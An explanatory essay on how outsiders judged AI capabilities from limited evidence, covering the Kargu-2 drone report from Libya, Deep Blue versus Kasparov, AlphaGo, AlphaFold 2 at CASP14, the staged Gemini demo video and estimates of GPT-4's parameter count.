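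The ICRC teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's wording. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

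Journalists noticed the passage in late May. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. The Independent ran the headline *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. A New York Times article preserved in the AI Incident Database said that the panel's 548-page report described the attack only briefly, and that the United Nations declined to comment. All these stories relied on the same few sentences, so they count as one estimate.

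The panel's wording supports less than the headlines claimed. Because of the word "or", it does not establish that an autonomous weapon carried out any particular attack. "Remotely engaged" could even suggest a human operator. The statement about programming describes what the weapons could do without a data link, but not whether their operators had one at the time. The panel also wrote that jamming had neutralised Haftar's drones, but this is no reason to think that the other side had lost contact with its own. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that the system had killed anyone.

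Even an attack without a data link would not show that the drone selected its own target. An operator might mark one truck for the drone to hit, or might send the drone to search an area and attack whatever its software recognised as a truck. Both count as "fire and forget", but the drone selects the target only in the second case. According to KPBS (2021), the Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually, so identifying a drone as a Kargu-2 does not show which mode its operators used.

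STM's statements don't resolve the question, because a weapons company has reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and to play it down during a scandal. STM had advertised that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to select and engage targets, but after the UN report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, as reported in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

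The panel's identification of the Kargu-2 in Libya stands, and nobody disputed that it was an attack drone, so outsiders were right about the drone's existence and purpose. The claim that it carried out the first autonomous attack on people can't be scored, because no disclosure has confirmed or refuted it. Wreckage can identify a drone and video can show it diving, but neither shows whether an operator approved the target. To tell, outsiders would need the drone's software settings and a record of the commands it received, which probably only its operators or STM would have.

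## What Deep Blue's and AlphaGo's published games revealed

In a chess or Go match, outsiders see every move the machine makes, and experts can judge each one. Matches therefore gave much better evidence of what IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could do than armies release about their drones. But outsiders had only a few games to study, and both companies kept improving their systems in private before the most important matches. Some of the world's best players misjudged both machines.

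### What Kasparov knew about Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the first game, studied the machine's play, found weaknesses and won three of the remaining five. IBM then prepared for a May 1997 rematch in New York. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes the preparations as secret. Outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the machine's chess chips and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full time on its chess knowledge. IBM's team could study all of Kasparov's published games. He had none from the new machine, although a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had played exhibitions around the country.

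Kasparov had only the 1996 games and his experience of ordinary chess programs to prepare him for the 1997 rematch with Deep Blue. Most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the team had roughly doubled the machine's speed and added features to the chips so that they recognised more patterns. It could now search 100 to 200 million positions a second. It usually looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead, and in some lines 20 or more. Yet Campbell thought the match would most likely be drawn, so even someone with full access to Deep Blue was unsure how it would do against a champion.

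### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, two of his pawns were close to becoming queens and Deep Blue was clearly losing. On its 44th move, Deep Blue slid a rook to the far end of the board, where it did nothing to stop the pawns, and IBM's team resigned a move later.

The statistician Nate Silver told the story of this move in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. Ubergizmo (2012) reported that Kasparov could not understand its purpose and concluded that Deep Blue was playing at a higher level than he was. The more natural rook move would also have lost, but only after a long sequence, and Kasparov supposed that the computer had calculated that sequence to its end.

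Campbell gave Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, the much simpler explanation that a bug had made the machine play at random. It had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to a completely different one.

Kasparov's reasoning would have been sensible against a human. Strong players seldom move without a reason, so if a move looks strange, the observer has probably missed something. But a computer can play at championship level for 43 moves and then make one for no reason. An outsider who sees only the output can easily mistake a fault for a deliberate choice, especially if they already respect the system.

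It is less clear that the bug affected the match. Campbell had access to the machine but could only guess what Kasparov was thinking. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him.

### Suspicions of human help in game 2

In the second game, Deep Blue played White and slowly restricted Kasparov's pieces. By move 36 it could win two pawns with its queen. Kasparov was willing to lose them because he could then push a central pawn and activate his queen and bishop. Chess programs of the time usually took material when they could, and the grandmasters watching expected this one to do so, according to a column in The Independent. Instead, Deep Blue exchanged one pair of pawns and placed its bishop in front of the central pawn, which prevented the counterattack and left Kasparov with almost nothing useful to do.

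Kasparov thought that only the best players in the world could find such a move, and after game 3 he suggested publicly that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. The end of game 2 also made him suspicious. He had resigned, but the next day his team told him that he could have forced a draw by checking the white king endlessly. He could not see how a machine capable of the bishop move could have overlooked an "easy" draw.

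Schaeffer and Plaat answered both points. By their account, Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, compared with its usual three. It had first rated a queen attack higher, but as it searched further ahead, it found Black's compensation and lowered the score for that plan. It could search far enough to find the advantages of the bishop move, but the draw was a few moves too deep. The same search therefore explains both the fine move and the mistake without human intervention.

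The missed draw is also stronger evidence that Kasparov overestimated the machine than the rook move is. He didn't look hard for a way to save the game because, as Greengard put it, "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". Within days of the match, Keene (1997) also wrote in *How Kasparov lost* that Deep Blue's calculating ability had awed the champion. Kasparov was not the only one who thought the game was over. The Independent's column called Black's final position "totally helpless".

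Kasparov lost the last game because of another guess about how computers behave. He played an opening move that allowed Deep Blue, playing White, to sacrifice a knight for a pawn. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had mixed up the order of two moves. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes his later explanation that he expected the knight to retreat, because machines don't give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. Deep Blue took the pawn at once, and Kasparov concluded that IBM's grandmasters had put the move into its library of openings. He resigned after 19 moves and lost the match 3½–2½. Campbell confirms that grandmasters had shaped Deep Blue's play, but they did so beforehand, by choosing openings and playing practice games against it.

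### What IBM's logs showed

Deep Blue recorded its calculations as it played, and these logs were the obvious way to test Kasparov's accusation. He asked for them during the match. In a Time article dated 26 May 1997, he complained that he still had not received the complete printouts. IBM gave Benjamin copies that year and put the logs on its website about three years later. IBM refused a rematch and retired the machine.

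Benjamin defended IBM against the charge of concealment in a comment on *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), an article by the chess writer Albert Silver. He said that IBM was finished with chess and that nobody but "a bunch of conspiracy theorists" cared about the logs. He also said that the logs listed every move Deep Blue played as its preferred choice just before it played it. Another commenter replied that IBM could have edited the logs, and that only a demonstration on the original machine, with the same settings, would prove anything.

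IBM was wrong to delay releasing the logs. The world champion had accused it of cheating, it was both his opponent and the match's sponsor, and it could have let an independent arbiter read the logs that week. Such a delay makes a disclosure less convincing even if the contents are genuine.

There is, however, good evidence that the logs are genuine. In 1998 the English grandmaster John Nunn, using the best software he had, was sure that Kasparov had missed a win in game 4 by not pushing a pawn on move 51. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) tested this with the chess program of the same name, which was much stronger, and found a rook move that would have saved the game for Deep Blue. In the log for that position, Deep Blue predicted the pawn push and planned to answer it with the same rook move. IBM could hardly have invented that line by hand when Nunn's analysis had missed it. This evidence doesn't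 cover the disputed moves in game 2, but it makes wholesale forgery implausible.

Albert Silver found that three leading programs of 2015 all chose Deep Blue's 36th move in game 2. His analysis with them also showed that the queen attack would have been strong if White had followed it with the bishop move instead of taking pawns, so Deep Blue had more than one way to win. Results from modern programs can't prove what a 1997 computer was able to find, but together with Deep Blue's logs and the account of its search, they leave little reason to believe that a grandmaster secretly helped. The claim of human help during the game should be scored as wrong.

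The logs can also be used to check experts' judgments of individual Deep Blue moves, and the results are mixed. Nunn thought Deep Blue had no constructive plan at one point in game 3, and the log supports this, since the program's preferred move kept changing as it searched deeper. In game 4 he called one of its pawn advances "very ugly", but the chess engine Komodo 8 would have played it too.

### How strong Deep Blue was

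Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Deep Blue scored 58% over six games against Kasparov, who was then rated 2,820, so it performed at a rating of about 2,880. With so few games, the margin of error is around 200 points either way, so the result is consistent with a machine slightly better than Kasparov or somewhat worse.

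Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. Albert Silver compared the games with Deep Blue's logs (Silver 2015, in *Komodo 8*) and found a win that Kasparov had missed. Silver still considered Deep Blue far ahead of its time, because the best PC programs of 1997 gave little idea of how well it would play. By 2014 a smartphone program could outperform Deep Blue. When Kasparov studied the games for a book, he came to think less of both sides' play. Deep Blue was probably about as strong as the best humans of 1997, stronger than most experts had predicted but weaker than Kasparov feared after game 2.

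### AlphaGo's secret match with Fan Hui

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and in 1997 an amateur with less than a year's experience could often beat the best programs. AlphaGo combined a search of possible moves with neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning.

In October 2015, DeepMind invited the European champion, Fan Hui, to its London headquarters. AlphaGo beat him 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan told Nature that he had expected to win, and that he changed his strategy after the first game and fought harder. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, when it published a paper in Nature describing how AlphaGo worked. By then it had arranged a match in Seoul in March against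 Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade.

Professionals now had five official games to study, and they knew a lot about Fan, a 2-dan on a professional scale that runs to 9-dan, Lee's rank. According to the University of Toronto, some of whose computer scientists had worked on AlphaGo, the Go community concluded from the paper that the program could beat Fan but would not obviously beat Lee. *Part 4* (2016), a blog's collection of forecasts by top players, reports that almost none of them believed AlphaGo would win. They had seen it make apparent mistakes, and Fan make errors that Lee was very unlikely to repeat.

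Lee was even more confident, predicting that he would win 5–0, or at worst 4–1, according to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match* (2016). Some amateurs compared AlphaGo's progress with human careers. One argued that champions take far longer to rise from new professional to the top than to turn professional, and that AlphaGo had therefore done only the easy part.

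A forecaster on Good Judgment Open, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of beating Lee Sedol. The forecaster would have said 1%, but doubted that Lee would be able to see any of the games AlphaGo played before the match.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. In the second game it made several moves that surprised the commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The most famous was move 37, a stone placed unusually far from the edge. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake, because human players would rarely have considered it. Kasparov had made the opposite error with Deep Blue when he mistook a fault for a deep idea.

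### Five months of improvement

In a 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a later version, DeepMind published ratings for the earlier versions, using the same kind of scale as chess ratings.

| Version | Public games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | online, winter of 2016–17 | 4,858 |

AlphaGo gained 595 points between October and March. By the formula above, the March version should score about 97% against the October version. The gain was about as large as the gap between the two human opponents, since Fan was rated about 2,900 and a public ranking of professionals put Lee at roughly 3,500.

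These ratings come mainly from games between programs, and a program may improve more against its own earlier versions than against people. One contributor to the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi* (2016) made this point in February and suggested it was one reason DeepMind had needed Fan. The Lee match provides a check. A player rated 3,739 should score about 80% against one rated 3,500, and AlphaGo won four games out of five. One match can't confirm a rating, but this result gives no reason to doubt the 595 points.

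The experts can fairly object that they were asked to judge the October games and judged them correctly, and DeepMind's figures support them. With a rating of 3,144, the October version would have been expected to win only about one game in nine against Lee, and would have had about a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. Lee's forecast that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 would have had about a 90% chance of coming true against that version, but had less than a 1% chance against the March version.

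The professionals' estimate was an excellent reading of the evidence, but their forecast was wrong because they treated a five-month-old sample as current when Lee was going to play in March. The same problem arises with language models that developers keep improving before release. The experts could not have calculated the 595 points from the published games, but they knew that DeepMind was still working on AlphaGo and had months to do so. Lee seems to have allowed for improvement only over a longer period, since Engadget added that nobody should expect the same prediction from him in a few years.

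A better forecast would have started with the October estimate and allowed for a wide range of possible gains. The Good Judgment forecaster came closest, raising the odds from 1% to 10% because of games that outsiders had not seen. But the stated worry was that Lee could not prepare for AlphaGo, not that AlphaGo had become much stronger. Kasparov's preparation had also relied on old games. His sample of Deep Blue's play was 15 months old, and IBM had spent those months removing the weaknesses he had exploited.

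### Identifying "Master"

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player began beating professionals on Tygem, an online Go server, under the name Magister, later changed to Master. It won 60 games in a row, many against the best players in the world. Gu Li, a Chinese champion, offered 100,000 yuan to anyone who could beat it.

Many players suspected that Master was AlphaGo, and on 4 January 2017 DeepMind confirmed it. Identifying Master was easier than forecasting the Lee match, because no human had ever had such a run against this opposition and few programs were plausible candidates. DeepZenGo, a leading Japanese program, had lost a match to the veteran Cho Chikun weeks earlier. DeepMind also had an obvious reason to test its program against strong humans without publicity. In February 2016, a British amateur in the same forum thread had written that it would be surprising if DeepMind did not test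 AlphaGo anonymously on Tygem before it played Lee.

Outsiders also had better evidence, because they had dozens of games instead of five, against many opponents, and were watching the current version. Because Master never lost, though, they could estimate only a minimum for its strength. Sixty straight wins make it likely that its true expected score was above 95%, which means a lead of at least 500 rating points over its typical opponent. If those opponents were near Lee's level, Master's rating was probably above about 4,000. DeepMind later put it at 4,858.

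## Demonstrations of AlphaFold 2 and Gemini before the details were published

In November 2020 DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had matched the accuracy of laboratory experiments for most of the proteins in an international contest. In December 2023 its parent company, Google, published a video in which a new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what they were doing. Outsiders, who could not use either system at the time, judged AlphaFold 2's abilities correctly with little information from DeepMind about how it worked. Many of them misjudged Gemini's abilities, even though Google had explained on the same day how it had prompted the model.

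### How CASP14 scored AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested how well computers can predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out but not made public, or are about to work out. They send out the sequences, and contestants usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures, and CASP publishes every prediction. In the 14th round, CASP14, 97 research groups took part, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

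The main measure of accuracy is the global distance test, or GDT. An assessor lays the prediction over the experimental structure and finds what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the score as the average of the four percentages:

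GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 82.5. Random predictions get about 20. CASP's chair, John Moult, informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiments.

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and 87.0 in the hardest category, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). The group led by David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, came second. CASP ranks groups by adding up how many standard deviations each group's predictions were above the average for each target. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 90.8 for the next group. These totals show how far AlphaFold 2 stood out from the field, but not how much more accurate it was. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å,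 compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method, leaving out the worst-placed 5% of each structure.

AlphaFold 2's result was so good that the organisers worried DeepMind might have cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore set an extra test, of a kind Kasparov never got for Deep Blue. The task was to predict the structure of a membrane protein from an ancient group of microbes. AlphaFold 2's models helped Lupas's laboratory solve the structure, which it had failed to do for almost a decade.

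Specialists had expected much slower progress. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, Mohammed AlQuraishi (2020), a computational biologist who had built a prediction system, recalled that two years earlier he had expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022. He had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. Even when he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed its system had scored about 80. He had extrapolated from the field's past progress, but DeepMind had found something new.

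### What outsiders could work out from a talk

Researchers usually predict a protein's shape using similar proteins from other species. They line up the sequences in an "alignment" and look for pairs of amino acids that tend to change together, because these probably touch in the folded protein. Earlier programs condensed the alignment into statistics about pairs, predicted the distances between amino acids, and used a separate procedure to build a shape that fitted those distances.

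DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 to the conference only in outline. AlQuraishi complained that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", and Kryshtafovych and colleagues agree that it fell short of the detail CASP expects. Still, it contained some valuable clues. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five:

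- The network started from the alignment itself instead of statistics about it.
- It used attention, a mechanism by which a network learns which parts of its input to combine, however far apart they are.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances.
- An "equivariant transformer", a component that treats a protein the same way however it is rotated, then refined the positions of the atoms.
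- DeepMind had trained all the stages together to make the final shape accurate.

DeepMind had disclosed these points itself, but AlQuraishi also guessed at details it had not disclosed, warning that he could be very wrong. His guesses can be checked against the full method, which DeepMind published in July 2021 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

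| Question | AlQuraishi's guess in December 2020 | What DeepMind had done |
|---|---|---|
| How many times does the network revise its reading of the alignment? | A few hundred | 192: 48 blocks, run four times |
| How do distances become a 3D shape? | Through a rough cloud of points | All amino acids start at one point, and the network moves them into place |
| What is the equivariant transformer? | Something like a recently published design, applied about ten times | A different design, applied eight times |
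| Why does a prediction need so much computing? | Perhaps several runs from random starts | Repeated random sampling, and a steep rise in cost for long proteins |

The first guess was right, the second was wrong, and the other two were partly right. The question about computing arose because Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said that a prediction took hours or days on 5 to 40 graphics chips (GPUs). AlQuraishi thought this "insane" for the architecture as he understood it. Jumper and colleagues later reported that a single model with the contest's settings needed about 9 minutes on one chip for a protein of 384 amino acids and 18 hours for one of 2,500. Those timings used faster code than DeepMind ran in the contest. The repeated sampling had made AlphaFold 2 eight times slower and barely more accurate.

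AlQuraishi did not anticipate several other components. DeepMind used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. It hid parts of the alignments and made the network fill them in. It also designed the network around triangles of amino acids, since the distance between two of them limits how far each can be from a third. AlphaFold 2 then fed its finished prediction back through the whole network three more times, which DeepMind called recycling.

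Outsiders who knew the components also didn't know which ones mattered. Many had been especially interested in the equivariant transformer, but when DeepMind removed its central mechanism, accuracy hardly changed as long as the network could still recycle its predictions. AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, called this possibly his biggest surprise, although he had worked on similar methods for two years.

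### RoseTTAFold, a test by rebuilding

Baker's group tested the clues by building a system from them. Baek and colleagues tried many combinations of the five ideas and first produced a network with two tracks, one for the alignment and one for the distance map. It did considerably better than the group's CASP14 entry. They then added a third track for 3D coordinates and let information flow among all three, which improved the predictions again, and called the resulting system RoseTTAFold.

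On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly outperformed every other entry in the comparison except AlphaFold 2. The experimental structures were known by then, so the test was not blind, but the predictions were fully automatic. The group also entered RoseTTAFold in CAMEO, a continuous blind test that uses new structures before their publication. Over five weeks in May and June 2021, it beat all the other servers, which did not include AlphaFold 2, on 69 medium and hard proteins. RoseTTAFold's models also helped solve four structures from X-ray data where earlier attempts had failed. Models from the group's previous program were not good enough to do this.

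Baek and colleagues described their accuracy as "approaching" DeepMind's, which is fair. They suggested that the gap might be due to their smaller hardware, a different design or DeepMind's use of more computing per prediction. After a search for related sequences that took an hour and a half, RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card for a protein of up to 400 amino acids.

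The rebuilt system shows that a short list of ideas was enough for a strong academic group to get close to AlphaFold 2's performance in about six months, but not that the two systems worked in the same way. The third track was the group's own idea, added partly because they thought AlphaFold 2 processed 3D coordinates only after it had finished with sequences and distances. They did not know about recycling, which fed the coordinates back to the start of the network. They had tried feeding predicted structures back into their own network, but could not reliably pick out the better results. Attempts to rebuild OpenAI's o1 have the same limitation, since a copy can perform well for different reasons.

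DeepMind's lead may have been much longer than six months. AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, estimated that academics would have needed at least five or six years to reach AlphaFold 2 by themselves. Nobody can check that figure, but it is compatible with RoseTTAFold's quick success, because Baker's group knew from CASP14 that the problem could be solved and roughly how, and had already learned from the first AlphaFold, which won the previous contest in 2018.

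### The Gemini video

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 as a "multimodal" model, one that handles images and other media as well as text. In the accompanying video, *Hands on with Gemini*, a person played rock-paper-scissors, shuffled cups and pointed at a map. Gemini seemed to follow the action and reply aloud, almost without delay.

Many viewers concluded that Gemini could understand live video. TechCrunch's reviewer found the performance "pretty mind-blowing" and became less sceptical that Google could compete. DailyAI said in *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) that it had taken the video at face value and missed the opening text, which mentioned "a series of images". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, another notice said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. A viewer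 who read that notice could reasonably have thought the conversation was real but slower.

Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, then got a fuller explanation from Google. The company had filmed the hands first, then run Gemini using "still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", as quoted in Deseret News (2023). The voice in the video read out the human side of that exchange. According to Ars Technica's *Google’s best Gemini AI demo video was fabricated*, the researchers also picked the best interactions and edited them together.

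Google had already published much of this on the day of the announcement. In *How it's Made* (2023), Chen, a creative director at Google, showed the kinds of prompts behind the video. Given only a picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when given all three hand positions together and the hint that this was a game. For the cup trick, the prompt explained the positions, gave a notation for the ball's location and included two worked swaps before the question about a third. Chen admitted that Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball when someone swapped two empty cups. The prompt for the map game set out the rules and gave an example round, although the video made the game look like Gemini's own invention. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* (2023) found Gemini's performance impressive, but not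 the same as inventing a game.

These differences matter because much of the difficulty of understanding video is noticing which moments are important. Someone who picks out three still frames and adds a hint has already done that part. Selecting the best attempts also hides how often a model fails. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Google did not say how many attempts it made, so viewers could not tell from the video how reliable Gemini was.

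Outsiders couldn't yet check for themselves, because Chen promised only that they would "soon" be able to try such prompts in Google's developer tool. The BBC judged Gemini's capabilities with still images and typed prompts to be very similar to GPT-4's. An undated Google guide lists later models that accept up to about an hour of video, one of which also works with an interface for live interaction. By 2026 developers could build real-time conversation into applications that also took in video and audio, according to AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (2026).

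Viewers correctly inferred that Gemini could recognise objects and reason about a sequence of pictures, but those who believed they were watching a live conversation were wrong, whatever later models can do. It is still unknown whether the December 2023 model could have held such a conversation with the right software, because neither the video nor Google's explanation included a test of this.

### Who set the tasks and who saw the failures

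DeepMind could not choose its proteins at CASP14, look up the answers or withdraw a bad prediction. The assessors scored it by the same measure as every other group, and outsiders could examine its worst results. AlQuraishi counted five of its 93 predictions that scored below 70. For the Gemini demonstration, Google chose the tasks, the frames, the prompts and which attempts to show, and nobody else scored them.

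Independent scoring was probably the least important difference. Viewers could see that Gemini had named the right game, so an assessor would only have confirmed it. They needed to know how much help Gemini had received and how often it had failed. Scoring mattered more in the protein contest, because nobody can tell by looking at a prediction whether it is within 1 Å of the truth.

A serious objection to relying on contests is that they measure performance only on the tasks they set. DeepMind called AlphaFold 2 a solution to a "50-year-old grand challenge", but CASP14's main test concerned single proteins. Most proteins work in combination with other molecules, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found little progress on predicting complexes of several proteins. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) mentioned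 the restriction to single proteins in a note to editors. The contest also did not test whether AlphaFold 2 could predict the process by which a protein folds, which AlQuraishi regards as a separate and unsolved problem.

The scores also partly reflected human work. DeepMind had entered the category that allows human intervention, and its researchers intervened on a few targets. For one section of a large viral protein, AlphaFold 2's first prediction would have scored 16.6. The researchers noticed that the program had low confidence in it and reworked the inputs, and the version they submitted scored 83.3. By the end of the contest, they had improved the program enough to score 82.3 without help.

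Even the official structures used to judge the predictions were imperfect. The International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14* points out that cooling a protein to very low temperatures for an experiment can change details of its structure. For one of AlphaFold 2's apparent failures, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best predictions fitted some of the laboratory measurements better than the official structure did.

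Even so, CASP14 was better evidence than the Gemini video, because the contest's rules and targets were public and a careful reader could tell which claims went beyond them. Its main result also held up on a larger sample. Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in its training data and found a median error of 1.46 Å. That is worse than the 0.96 Å at CASP14, but whole chains are harder to predict than the separate sections that CASP scored. In the larger tests, DeepMind also found that accuracy fell substantially when AlphaFold 2 had fewer than about 30 related sequences to work with, whereas at CASP14 it had seemed to do equally well however few it had.

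## The size and training of GPT-4

OpenAI has not published the full method behind GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, so outsiders have had to estimate its size and the resources used to train it. Their estimates of its size ranged from about 340 billion to 100 trillion parameters. The most detailed account, from July 2023, was largely a leak, and much of what seems to confirm it may come from the same sources.

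### The 100-trillion rumour

In August 2021 Cerebras, a startup that makes unusually large AI chips, announced that a cluster of them could run a network with 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Wired in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* that "from talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters", and that it would not be ready for several years. That would have made it nearly 600 times the size of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

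Feldman was repeating a figure he said he had heard, rather than making an estimate. He was also selling hardware that only a model of about that size would need.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon contradicted him at an online meetup of about 250 people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI* (2021), Altman said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more computing power, and that OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters. Nobody recorded the event. The only public notes were removed at Altman's request, and some attendees thought they distorted his answers. The rumour persisted, and by January 2023 a chart comparing the two models' supposed sizes had gone viral. Tech Monitor reported that Altman denied the figure again in an interview that month and called the rumour mill "a ridiculous thing".

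Outsiders could have rejected the figure of 100 trillion parameters without Altman's help, at least for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" research had found that developers get the most from a given amount of compute by increasing parameters and training data in proportion. A model ten times larger therefore needs ten times the data and a hundred times the compute. That same month, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated in *The AI Brick Wall* (2023) that a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train and occupy 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for three months. One with 10 trillion would cost about $30 billion and take a million chips more than two years. By the same rule, one with 100 trillion would have cost about $3 trillion.

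Patel put the practical limit for dense models somewhere between 1 and 10 trillion parameters. His argument did not rule out a mixture-of-experts model with far more, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. He expected GPT-4 to get past the limit with newer techniques.

### Guesses after OpenAI withheld the size

OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 gave GPT-4's scores on many examinations but, citing competition and safety, withheld its size, hardware, training compute and data. The report said OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but outsiders could not use that ratio to estimate GPT-4's compute because they did not know the smaller models' compute either.

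The forum thread *GPT-4 Specs* includes several attempts to infer the model's size. One contributor calculated that a model that fits on a single server with eight A100s can have at most about 343 billion parameters, because the server has up to 640 gigabytes of memory and each parameter normally takes two bytes. The arithmetic was correct, but the contributor acknowledged that OpenAI could have split GPT-4 across several servers.

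Another contributor used Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The Chinchilla rule works out at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters, the compute formula becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Epoch AI's published figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 420 billion parameters. The contributor estimated 400 billion, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion, and also assumed a dense model.

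Others in the thread trusted the news site Semafor, whose anonymous sources had put GPT-4 at 1 trillion parameters. Of the three figures, this leaked one was the closest to what came out that summer.

### The SemiAnalysis account

In June 2023 George Hotz, a hacker and founder of a self-driving company, said that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were sharing such information privately but didn't want to say it publicly.

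On 10 July SemiAnalysis published a much fuller description for paying subscribers. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, said they had gathered the information "from many sources", which they did not name. The details soon leaked in turn, onto Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them:

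- GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers.
- It had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and used two of them for each token.
- OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, at a cost of around $63 million.

The leaked text also listed about 55 billion parameters shared by all tokens. The numbers are consistent, since sixteen experts plus the shared parameters total 1.83 trillion, and two experts plus the shared parameters total 277 billion active parameters.

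Hotz's version gives almost the same total, 1.76 trillion, but with half as many experts, each twice the size. Two people with access may have described the model slightly differently. Or one description may have become garbled as it spread, which Chintala's remark makes easy to believe.

OpenAI has never confirmed the total, so the comparison below shows only how far earlier figures were from the leaked one.

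| Basis of the figure | Parameters | Compared with 1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman's talks with OpenAI | 100 trillion | 56 times higher |
| Memory of one server | at most 343 billion | 5 times lower |
| Chinchilla rule for dense models | 400 billion | 4.5 times lower |
| Semafor's anonymous sources | 1 trillion | 1.8 times lower |
| Hotz | 1.76 trillion | almost the same |

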